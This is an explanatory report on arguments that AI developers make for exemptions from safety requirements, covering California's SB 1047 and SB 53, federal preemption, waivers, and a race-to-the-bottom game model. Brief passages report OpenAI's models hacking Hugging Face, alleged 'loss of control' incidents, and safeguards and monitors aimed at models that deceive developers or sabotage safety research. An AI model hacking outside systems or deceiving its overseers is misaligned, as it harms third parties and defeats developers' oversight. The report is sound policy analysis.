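# Competitive and talent arguments for exempting AI developers from safety requirements, and how they are assessed

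## What does it mean to exempt an AI developer from a safety requirement?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They work under safety requirements, which are duties to test, secure, monitor, report on or hold back an AI system. Legislatures impose some of these duties, and the companies impose others on themselves. An exemption is any relief from such a duty. A developer gets one when a legislature drops a bill, a statute leaves the company out, an agency grants it a waiver, or the company loosens its own policy. Developers and their allies often defend exemptions by arguing that the requirement would make the developer fall behind a rival, drive researchers to another employer or state, or delay research.

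### Where the requirements come from

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), dated September 29, 2025, is an example of a safety requirement in law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and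 the larger ones must also send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house.

The second source of requirements is the developer's own published policy. SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company, but a large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise can acquire legal force. It isn't always clear which promises do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a *Preparedness Framework* that addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That threshold is far higher than California's. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them.

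The third source is internal rules on security and review, which staff follow during research, often long before a product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. OpenAI then tightened its rules, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Software that executes model-written code must now run in stronger isolation. Automated monitors watch training and evaluation runs in which capable models use tools, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff may follow rules like these in practice before anyone writes them down as policy. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier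 run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that it was still working on a framework to codify this.

### The forms an exemption takes

A legislature grants the most complete exemption when it lets a bill die. Utah's HB 286, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same two thresholds as California's act and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. Then a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators make this kind of decision and their votes are public, but the pressure on them is harder to see. The public knows of this letter because a news site reported it.

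The executive branch can also withdraw an existing duty. The Trump administration canceled earlier requirements that developers share safety test results with the federal government, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Six companies have since signed a voluntary White House accord on safety protocols and internal monitoring. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

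Size thresholds and carve-outs exempt some developers or activities from a rule that still binds the rest. California's legislators wrote in their act's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. They also excluded lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. Anyone can read these exemptions in the statute, but outsiders mostly have to estimate whether a particular company has crossed a threshold, because they don't know how much computing power it used. The act requires California's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends new definitions, whether parties other than the developer could verify them.

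Preemption occurs when a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. It exempts developers only to the extent that the federal rule is weaker than the state rule it displaces, and much of the American argument is about that difference. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts at preemption by late November 2026 had come from the executive branch, and none was a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, later sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that a president or an agency has the power to override state AI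 laws.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan began reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. That version would give developers no relief from stricter state laws, although someone would still have to decide which laws are stricter. Not all supporters of preemption describe it as relief. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December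 panel where Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said that the aim was a consistent national standard and that preemption for its own sake was "not really an objective".

A waiver leaves a rule in place but temporarily excuses a named applicant from it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules. Tech Policy Press reported that a waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a total of ten years if each renewal also lasted two years. An official would decide on each waiver without a vote in Congress. Congress would receive regular reports on how often rules were waived or modified, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*.

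Delaying a requirement is a less conspicuous way to exempt developers from it. Lawmakers pass the rule and take credit for it, but set a later start date or postpone the existing one. Utah's Digital Choice Act is an example from a related field. It requires social media services to let users take their data to a rival, and a follow-up bill in 2026 moved its start date to July 1, 2027. The new date is public, but companies don't have to comply until then, and the legislature can move the date again.

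A developer can also exempt itself from a requirement it set for itself. One way is to use a competitor clause, a passage in a safety policy that allows weaker safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. OpenAI has such a clause and promises to publicly acknowledge any use of it. Another way is to rewrite the policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't let any official veto the change.

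An exemption is least visible when a rule remains in place but nobody applies it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said this should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The group later claimed a general pattern in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writing that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. Such a charge is hard to prove or refute when the rule is ambiguous, and in this case OpenAI had both written the rule and applied it.

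Gaps in internal rules can stay hidden even longer. OpenAI disclosed only after the Hugging Face hack that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Perhaps no rule required full coverage, in which case the requirement was narrower than an outsider might have assumed and OpenAI was not exempted from it. Court cases may reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging in the new lawsuit that there were 80 incidents of "loss of control" and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

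### The three arguments

The competitive argument for relaxing a safety requirement is that a rival company or country would otherwise overtake the developer. The talent argument is that researchers would otherwise leave the company, the state or the country. The output argument is that the requirement would slow or reduce the developer's output of research and products.

Arguments about competition, talent and the pace of innovation are often made together. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2024) that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for "greater opportunity elsewhere". He continued, "Given those risks, we must protect America's AI edge". The competitive argument here depends on the other two, because the threat to America's lead comes from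 California losing talent and innovating more slowly. If few engineers would in fact have left, the competitive argument would have to rest on the claim about slower innovation. Kwon also asked for federal rules in place of state ones, so he sought an exemption from this bill and not from regulation as such.

### Why the claims are hard to assess

The developer knows its costs and its staff far better than the official who must decide or the public affected by the decision. It can see which projects a safeguard delayed, who resigned, and what reason they gave, while outsiders see what it chooses to release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. That is more than developers usually disclose, and it gives critics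 a figure to examine. But the figure is the company's own estimate, which OpenAI says varies a great deal between workloads, and it does not convert into weeks lost against a competitor.

The law makes only some of this information public. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, if it describes and justifies the redaction as far as those concerns allow. The incident reports and internal risk summaries sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its systems, but ITPro describes their work as testing models, monitoring and safeguards. That description doesn't include examining what a requirement costs or why researchers leave.

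The developer also gains if others believe the claim. A company that wants low costs may still face high ones, but what it stands to gain is a reason to ask how it arrived at its figures. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he forecasts from faster adoption of AI, rather than a measured cost, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the result depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

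A developer can also gain from stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, though it had lobbied against it the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might preserve the company's head start by creating an obstacle for competitors. In November, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in training as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Many requests for exemption rest on the same premise, that a company which holds back alone loses ground. That premise can support either dropping a requirement or extending it to everyone, depending on whether rivals can be brought under the same rule.

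Even candid claims are also hard to test, because they are predictions about a rule's effects, and no one can observe those effects if the claims defeat the rule. Once Utah's bill had died, there was no way to see whether it would have slowed a developer or driven anyone away. The closest substitute is a similar rule that did take effect. SB 53 has the same thresholds and 15-day deadline as the Utah bill, so its effects on developers are some evidence of what the Utah bill would have done.

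### Accuracy, sincerity and acceptance

Three questions about any such claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the audience accepts it. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, an executive may sincerely expect engineers to leave and be wrong, while a lobbyist may privately doubt a forecast he repeats, and it may still come true.

SB 53 contains a legal version of the first distinction. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also forbids larger developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. It excepts statements that were made "in good faith" and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable false statement still breaks the rule. The ban does not cover a prediction that a bill will send engineers to another state.

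People also doubt the sincerity of calls for restraint. The Associated Press reported that when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, some critics suspected them of courting investors before their companies' stock market listings. Even if the critics were right about the motive, that would not show whether slower development was a good idea.

Acceptance is the easiest of the three to observe, but it is the weakest evidence about the other two. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A senator in that majority could have fully accepted the argument that fifty different sets of rules would be costly and still have thought ten years was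 too long.

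## How do the competitive, talent and output arguments work?

A developer that asks for an exemption usually states part of its argument, such as the cost of a rule or the strength of a rival, and leaves listeners to supply the rest. Written out in full, the competitive argument has five premises:

1. The safety requirement costs the developer time or money.
2. The cost is large enough to change which developer or country leads.
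3. No similar requirement binds the rival.
4. The rival's lead would do more harm than the requirement prevents.
5. No milder remedy would protect the lead.

An official has a good competitive reason to relax the requirement if, and only if, they accept all five.

The first two premises are easy to confuse. OpenAI's figure for the overhead of monitoring, for example, supports the first but not the second. Speakers also tend to skip the fourth premise. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Cruz took for granted that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent. The fifth premise matters because a longer deadline, a cheaper form of the same test or public money for compliance might protect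 the lead while keeping most of the safety benefit.

The talent argument has a similar structure:

1. The requirement makes the work less attractive to researchers, or moves the work elsewhere.
2. Enough researchers would leave, or never come, to weaken the company, state or country.
3. They would go somewhere the requirement doesn't reach.
4. Their absence would do more harm than the requirement prevents.
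5. No milder remedy, such as higher pay or easier visas, would keep them.

The third premise usually fails for moves within one jurisdiction, because a researcher who changes companies there is still under the same law. The first premise can hold even if no researcher minds the rule. In a 2025 submission to a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI argued that investment flows to places with favorable rules and that "talent will concentrate where AI development and model training take place". On that account, researchers follow the work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), cites this submission. In a race, a departure can also help a rival as well as weaken the old employer, because the rival gains the researcher. Abiri notes that trade secret law and confidentiality agreements don't stop people from taking their methods and general know-how with them.

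The output argument needs only four premises, because it doesn't require a rival:

1. The requirement takes staff, computing power or time away from research and products.
2. Whatever the requirement does to help research and products doesn't make up for that loss.
3. The lost output is worth more than the harm that the requirement prevents.
4. No cheaper requirement would give the same protection.

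The second premise is needed because some safety work saves time later. IBM, for example, reports that it cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58% by adopting common standards for recording where data comes from. IBM was assessing its own program, and clearing data is very different from testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but the example shows how time saved later can offset time spent complying with a rule.

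The output argument can be made without the competitive one. If a rule delays a useful medicine by a year, patients go without it for that year whether or not a rival exists. More often, though, output is a step in the competitive argument, in which the rule slows the developer and the developer then loses its lead. Talent tends to be an earlier step in the same argument, as it was in OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. An official who hears all three claims may therefore be hearing one argument, and should not count it as three independent reasons. The official also needs to measure how much the rule slows the developer to assess the output argument, and how much more it slows the developer than the rival to assess the competitive one. For example, a rule that slows every developer by a month delays output by a month but doesn't change the developers' relative positions.

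### Who the rival is

If the rival is a domestic company under the same rule, both companies pay to comply, and the one that is ahead usually stays ahead. This can change if the cost falls unevenly, for instance because a small company pays as much for an audit as a large one. Uneven costs are a reason to adjust the rule for small companies or help them pay. Exempting them completely is riskier, because a threshold that exempts a close competitor can put the regulated company at the kind of disadvantage that exemptions are meant to prevent.

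A foreign company outside the rule is a more serious problem, because a national law may slow the home developer but not its rival. Officials still have to check whether the rival faces duties of its own. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before generative AI services reach the public, and according to Abiri the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. Chinese rules also restrict political content, so they may do little about the risks that an American safety law addresses. But the competitive argument depends only on how long a company is delayed, whether by censorship or by safety testing.

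A developer's own policy restrains no other company, at home or abroad. A uniform law also restrains domestic rivals, so only the worry about foreign ones remains.

### The condition for relief

Even if a rule does threaten a lead, the exemption may not be worth its price. It is worth it only if the following inequality holds:

(loss in the chance that the preferred developer leads) × (value of that lead) > (risk the rule removes) × (harm if it happens)

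The first term is the probability that the preferred developer leads without the rule, minus the probability that it leads with the rule. If those are 60% and 55%, the loss is 0.05. The value of the lead is how much better things would go if the preferred developer led than if the rival did, so it includes any harm the rival would do through carelessness or malice. This value depends heavily on who is judging. A government may see an enormous difference between an American and a Chinese lead but almost none between two companies in San Francisco, while those companies' shareholders would see a larger difference between the two.

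The risk the rule removes is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm. If a rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 3% to 2%, this term is 0.01, and the remaining 2% is not counted. The last term is the size of the harm, in the same units as the value of the lead.

With these invented numbers, the exemption is worthwhile only if the lead is worth more than a fifth of the harm from the catastrophe, since 0.05 times the value must exceed 0.01 times the harm. If the rule lowers the developer's chance of leading by only half a percentage point, the lead must be worth more than twice the harm. Someone who thinks a rival's lead would be terrible, but less terrible than the catastrophe, should accept the exemption in the first case and might well refuse it in the second. People who agree about China may therefore still disagree about the exemption because they have different estimates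 of how much a rule slows a developer.

Nobody can measure the value of a lead precisely, but the inequality shows what anyone making the argument has to claim. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made the whole claim for military AI when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system's goals don't quite match its users'. Arbel and Tokson reject settling the matter in advance. They accept that an American lead has some value, but argue that officials should weigh it against safety rule by rule, as they do for prescription drugs or coal-fired power plants.

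The inequality also leaves out how others react. If a rival responds to the exemption by cutting its own safeguards, the developer may gain no lead at all, and the extra risk from the rival should be added to the right-hand side.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that reaction. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster, so a safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

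Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. The paper calculates the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. Safety therefore falls as the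 number of teams or their enmity (e) rises, and it increases with μ because a team gains little from cutting corners when capability mostly decides the race.

What the teams know also changes the result. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
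| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, development is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. In that case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrower lead means fewer precautions. Warning the leader that a rival is only weeks behind would therefore make it less careful, if it believes the warning.

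Both results have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. In most settings, however, Armstrong and colleagues recommend fewer teams and less enmity, for example through mergers, joint projects or agreements to hold back together.

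The model has no regulator, but an invented example with the same scoring shows what an exemption can do. Company A has a capability of 5 and company B 4.7. Full safety takes 1 point off each company's score, and an exempt company drops all its precautions.

| Who must follow the rule | A's score | B's score | Winner | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 4 | 3.7 | A | Full |
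| Only A | 4 | 4.7 | B | None |
| Neither company | 5 | 4.7 | A | None |

B would lose with or without the rule, because the rule takes a point from each company and leaves A's lead at 0.3. B's complaint that it loses under the rule is therefore true, but the rule isn't the reason it loses. Exempting only B gives it a lead it could not otherwise have won, and the winner is now unsafe. If lawmakers exempt both companies to be fair, A still wins, and the only change is the loss of safety.

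The assumption that exempt companies drop every precaution is harsh. Suppose they chose their safety levels as the paper's teams do, with maximum enmity and public capabilities. If only B were exempt, it would keep a safety level of just under 0.7, which is enough to beat A's score of 4, and the chance of disaster would be about 30%. If both were exempt, A would keep only 0.3 to stay ahead of B, and the chance of disaster would be about 70%. Exempting both companies equally is therefore more dangerous than exempting B alone, because it sets off a race between them.

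Suppose instead that B is a foreign company that the law can't reach. The second row of the table then shows the effect of a national rule, and A's complaint is strong. But a full exemption only replaces an unsafe B with an unsafe A. A needs a score just above 4.7 to win, so it could keep almost 0.3 of its safety. Partial relief is better than full relief here, so the fifth premise of the competitive argument deserves more attention than it usually gets.

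These figures come from a very simple model. It counts only the winner's safety, so it leaves out harm from a losing team's system. It also assumes that safety precautions always slow a team down and never improve its product. The paper lists other factors it omits, such as uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that develops gradually instead of jumping straight to equilibrium. Most importantly, the model assumes that the race ends with one team winning. Arbel and Tokson deny that AI competition has such an end. If they are right, a team that falls behind can catch up later, so it has less reason to take safety risks than the model implies.

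### "If we don't, someone else will"

The weak form of the replacement argument is that a developer's restraint achieves nothing because someone else would build the same system anyway. The strong form adds that the other developer would be less careful. The public would then get the same technology at about the same time with worse safeguards, and the careful developer would have given up money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. On this view, restraint is harmful, and a developer that cares about safety has a duty to stay at the forefront of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a national version of this argument to the Senate in 2023. By Abiri's account, he said that a pause in American development would only give AI's power to adversaries with different values.

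Philosophers have studied for decades the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper on the claim "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that another scientist would take the job. Glover finds this suspicious because a hired killer could use the same excuse, as someone is always willing to do that work too. He also finds it hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, summarizes that view as "If your action would genuinely make no difference, it isn't wrong."

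Glover rejects the familiar reply, "What if everyone did the same?" Asking this doesn't change the answer if the description of the act includes the fact that a replacement is waiting, and leaving that fact out can lead to terrible choices. In his example, a state in a balance of terror disarms because everyone ought to disarm, and is destroyed because nobody else does. Developers who refuse to hold back alone are making much the same point.

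Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can do something more useful, while the person who takes it may never have cared about being useful. Refusing on principle can also lower the field's standing among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". For example, when people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Restraint could spread or collapse among AI developers in the same way, since each watches what the others do.

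Glover accepts that a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and no other job in sight might be justified in taking the work despite the side effects. He is also wary of people who avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. But he contrasts the obscure scientist with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could have mattered a great deal because so many people paid attention to him. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell's position, because there are few such companies and their choices affect what rivals, investors and governments regard as normal.

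In another of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. Each bandit claims to have harmed nobody noticeably, although the villagers have lost their lunch. Glover replies that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. This answers someone who says their share of the harm is tiny. It is less relevant to a leading developer that makes the replacement argument, which is that the whole harm would happen even without that developer.

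Whether a developer's restraint makes a difference depends on when a competitor would take its place and how carefully that competitor would act. A leading developer can speed up its own replacement. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release itself proved to competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek might have built it without o1's example, but perhaps not so soon. "Someone else will do it" can therefore be true partly because the developer saying it did it first, and the months that restraint would have gained matter if people use them to prepare.

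The replacement argument is also weaker against a law than against a voluntary pause. If the law binds the likely replacements, they can't lawfully do what the developer has given up, so the argument applies only to replacements outside the law's reach.

### Abiri's case against deregulation and the best case for relief

Abiri attacks the most sweeping form of the competitive argument, the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters would have to claim that the inequality above holds for every safety rule. Abiri argues that they need three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than lightly governed development takes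 away. He calls the second the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing because it means that drag is high.

Abiri answers the first argument by saying that AI capabilities spread quickly. Developers publish their methods, researchers change jobs, and efficiency gains let followers match leaders with less money. He cites one popular ranking on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year, though the figures end in February 2025. If a lead lasts only months, it is usually less valuable, so an exemption to protect it achieves less. But rapid spread also weakens the case for the rule, which Abiri discusses less. If a less careful rival will have the same dangerous capability within months, a national rule may only delay the harm. His answer would be stronger if followers depended on the leader's discoveries, as the example of o1 suggests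 they sometimes do, because slowing the leader would then slow everyone.

His case against the second assumption is more mixed. He draws on financial, environmental and drug regulation to argue that clear rules can speed innovation, and cites a game-theoretic model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime in which strict regulation becomes the best choice when foreign competition is strong. But that model measures consumer welfare, not military advantage. Abiri uses the ERNIE Bot episode to show that Chinese companies are regulated too, but the six-month delay is also evidence that a review before release can slow a developer considerably. He concedes that badly designed rules hold back innovation, and gives as an example the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis.

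On security, Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the means to make biological weapons in the medium term, and later encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. Each country would cut its safeguards for fear of the other, and both would end up less safe. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation", and it resembles the invented case in which both companies get an exemption and the same one stays ahead. As evidence that China responds to the same pressure, he cites its decision to drop blanket licensing from its generative AI rules in 2023. He acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are opaque and that the evidence about its motives is circumstantial.

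The best case for exempting developers from safety requirements builds on Abiri's concession that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a single year of superiority were decisive. Some technological leads have lasted much longer. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. AI could produce a lasting lead if a system became good enough to improve itself, because each improvement would speed up the next. A country a few months ahead when that began might never lose its lead, and a rule that delayed it by those months would do it great harm.

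Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would happen. They argue that the returns would have to grow exponentially, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would probably slow the leader until competitors' systems began improving themselves too. Even if they are wrong, the scenario doesn't automatically favor an exemption. The failure of a rapidly self-improving system could be catastrophic, so the harm to be weighed against the lead grows along with the lead's value.

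Supporters of an exemption need to show more than that a rival is dangerous and a lead is valuable. Their case is strongest against a rule that delays a developer by months, does little to reduce the risk, and doesn't apply to a close foreign competitor. A slow approval process that duplicates tests the developer already runs might be such a rule. The exemption could then cover only the duplicated step, and the developer would still have to run the tests.

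## Where have these arguments been made against proposed laws, and what was decided?

Since 2023, officials in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have had to decide whether a safety requirement would make them lose companies, researchers or a lead over China. The two governors who blocked or weakened a bill gave mostly other reasons. The Trump administration has adopted the competitive argument, and it kept to it in 2026 even as OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding national rules.

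### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to test each model for safety before release and be able to shut down any copy still under their control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models harmed the public.

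OpenAI's letter of August 21, 2024 had one sentence about engineers leaving the state and much more about who should regulate AI. Jason Kwon wrote that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would dilute the federal government's expertise by competing with it for "scarce talent and resources". This is a second talent argument, about officials instead of researchers. He also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who saw a "real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions". He didn't estimate how many engineers would leave or name a provision that would make them leave.

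Investors argued more strongly that companies would leave California. In an open letter signed by more than 140 companies, the start-up investor Y Combinator said the bill would create a "massive incentive to move this innovation out of California", because companies elsewhere would be free of the burden, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, set up a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes that both firms presented themselves as defenders of small companies while owning stakes in OpenAI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) argued that small companies would suffer, even though few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training a model,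 because the bill could hinder the open models they use to compete with larger companies.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* and the venture capital association NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) both warned that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". Because the wording is identical, an official should not count the letters as two independent assessments. The coalition also argued specifically that falling computing costs would put early developers at a disadvantage. A company that spent more than $100 million on a model would be regulated permanently, while a competitor could train a similar model six months later for less and escape the law. Lawmakers could have addressed this by changing the threshold.

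Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, had already answered the claim about leaving. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a company could escape only by giving up the state's market. This reply is strong because it follows from the bill's text, and it defeats the third premise of the talent argument, that people would go somewhere the requirement doesn't reach. Wiener also wrote that the large developers had already promised the White House to do such testing, which suggests that the added cost would have been small. His appeal to history was weaker because he said that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy and climate laws and that it "never works out that way", but gave no figures for companies that left or never came. His reply also doesn't cover a Chinese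 developer with no business in California.

Wiener replied to OpenAI's letter by saying that it "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the provisions on weapons but not to what those provisions required. Lawmakers had by then eased the bill somewhat by removing, at Anthropic's suggestion, the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened.

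Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and computing power. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

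Newsom's veto message did not rely on competition or talent. He noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't predict that any would leave, and he named no rival. He made the output argument only briefly, when he warned about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also rejected OpenAI's main point, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His reasons would support a broader law that covered smaller models, the opposite of what the start-ups wanted. We can't tell from the message whether lobbying also influenced him. After the veto, Wiener complained that AI companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024).

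### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier AI. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom Fortune (2024) had listed among SB 1047's opponents. The group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models and relied mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

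In August 2025, while California was considering new rules, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to a 1970 law that OpenAI (2025) said had made it "dramatically harder to build housing in the state". He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors faced "inconsistent standards".

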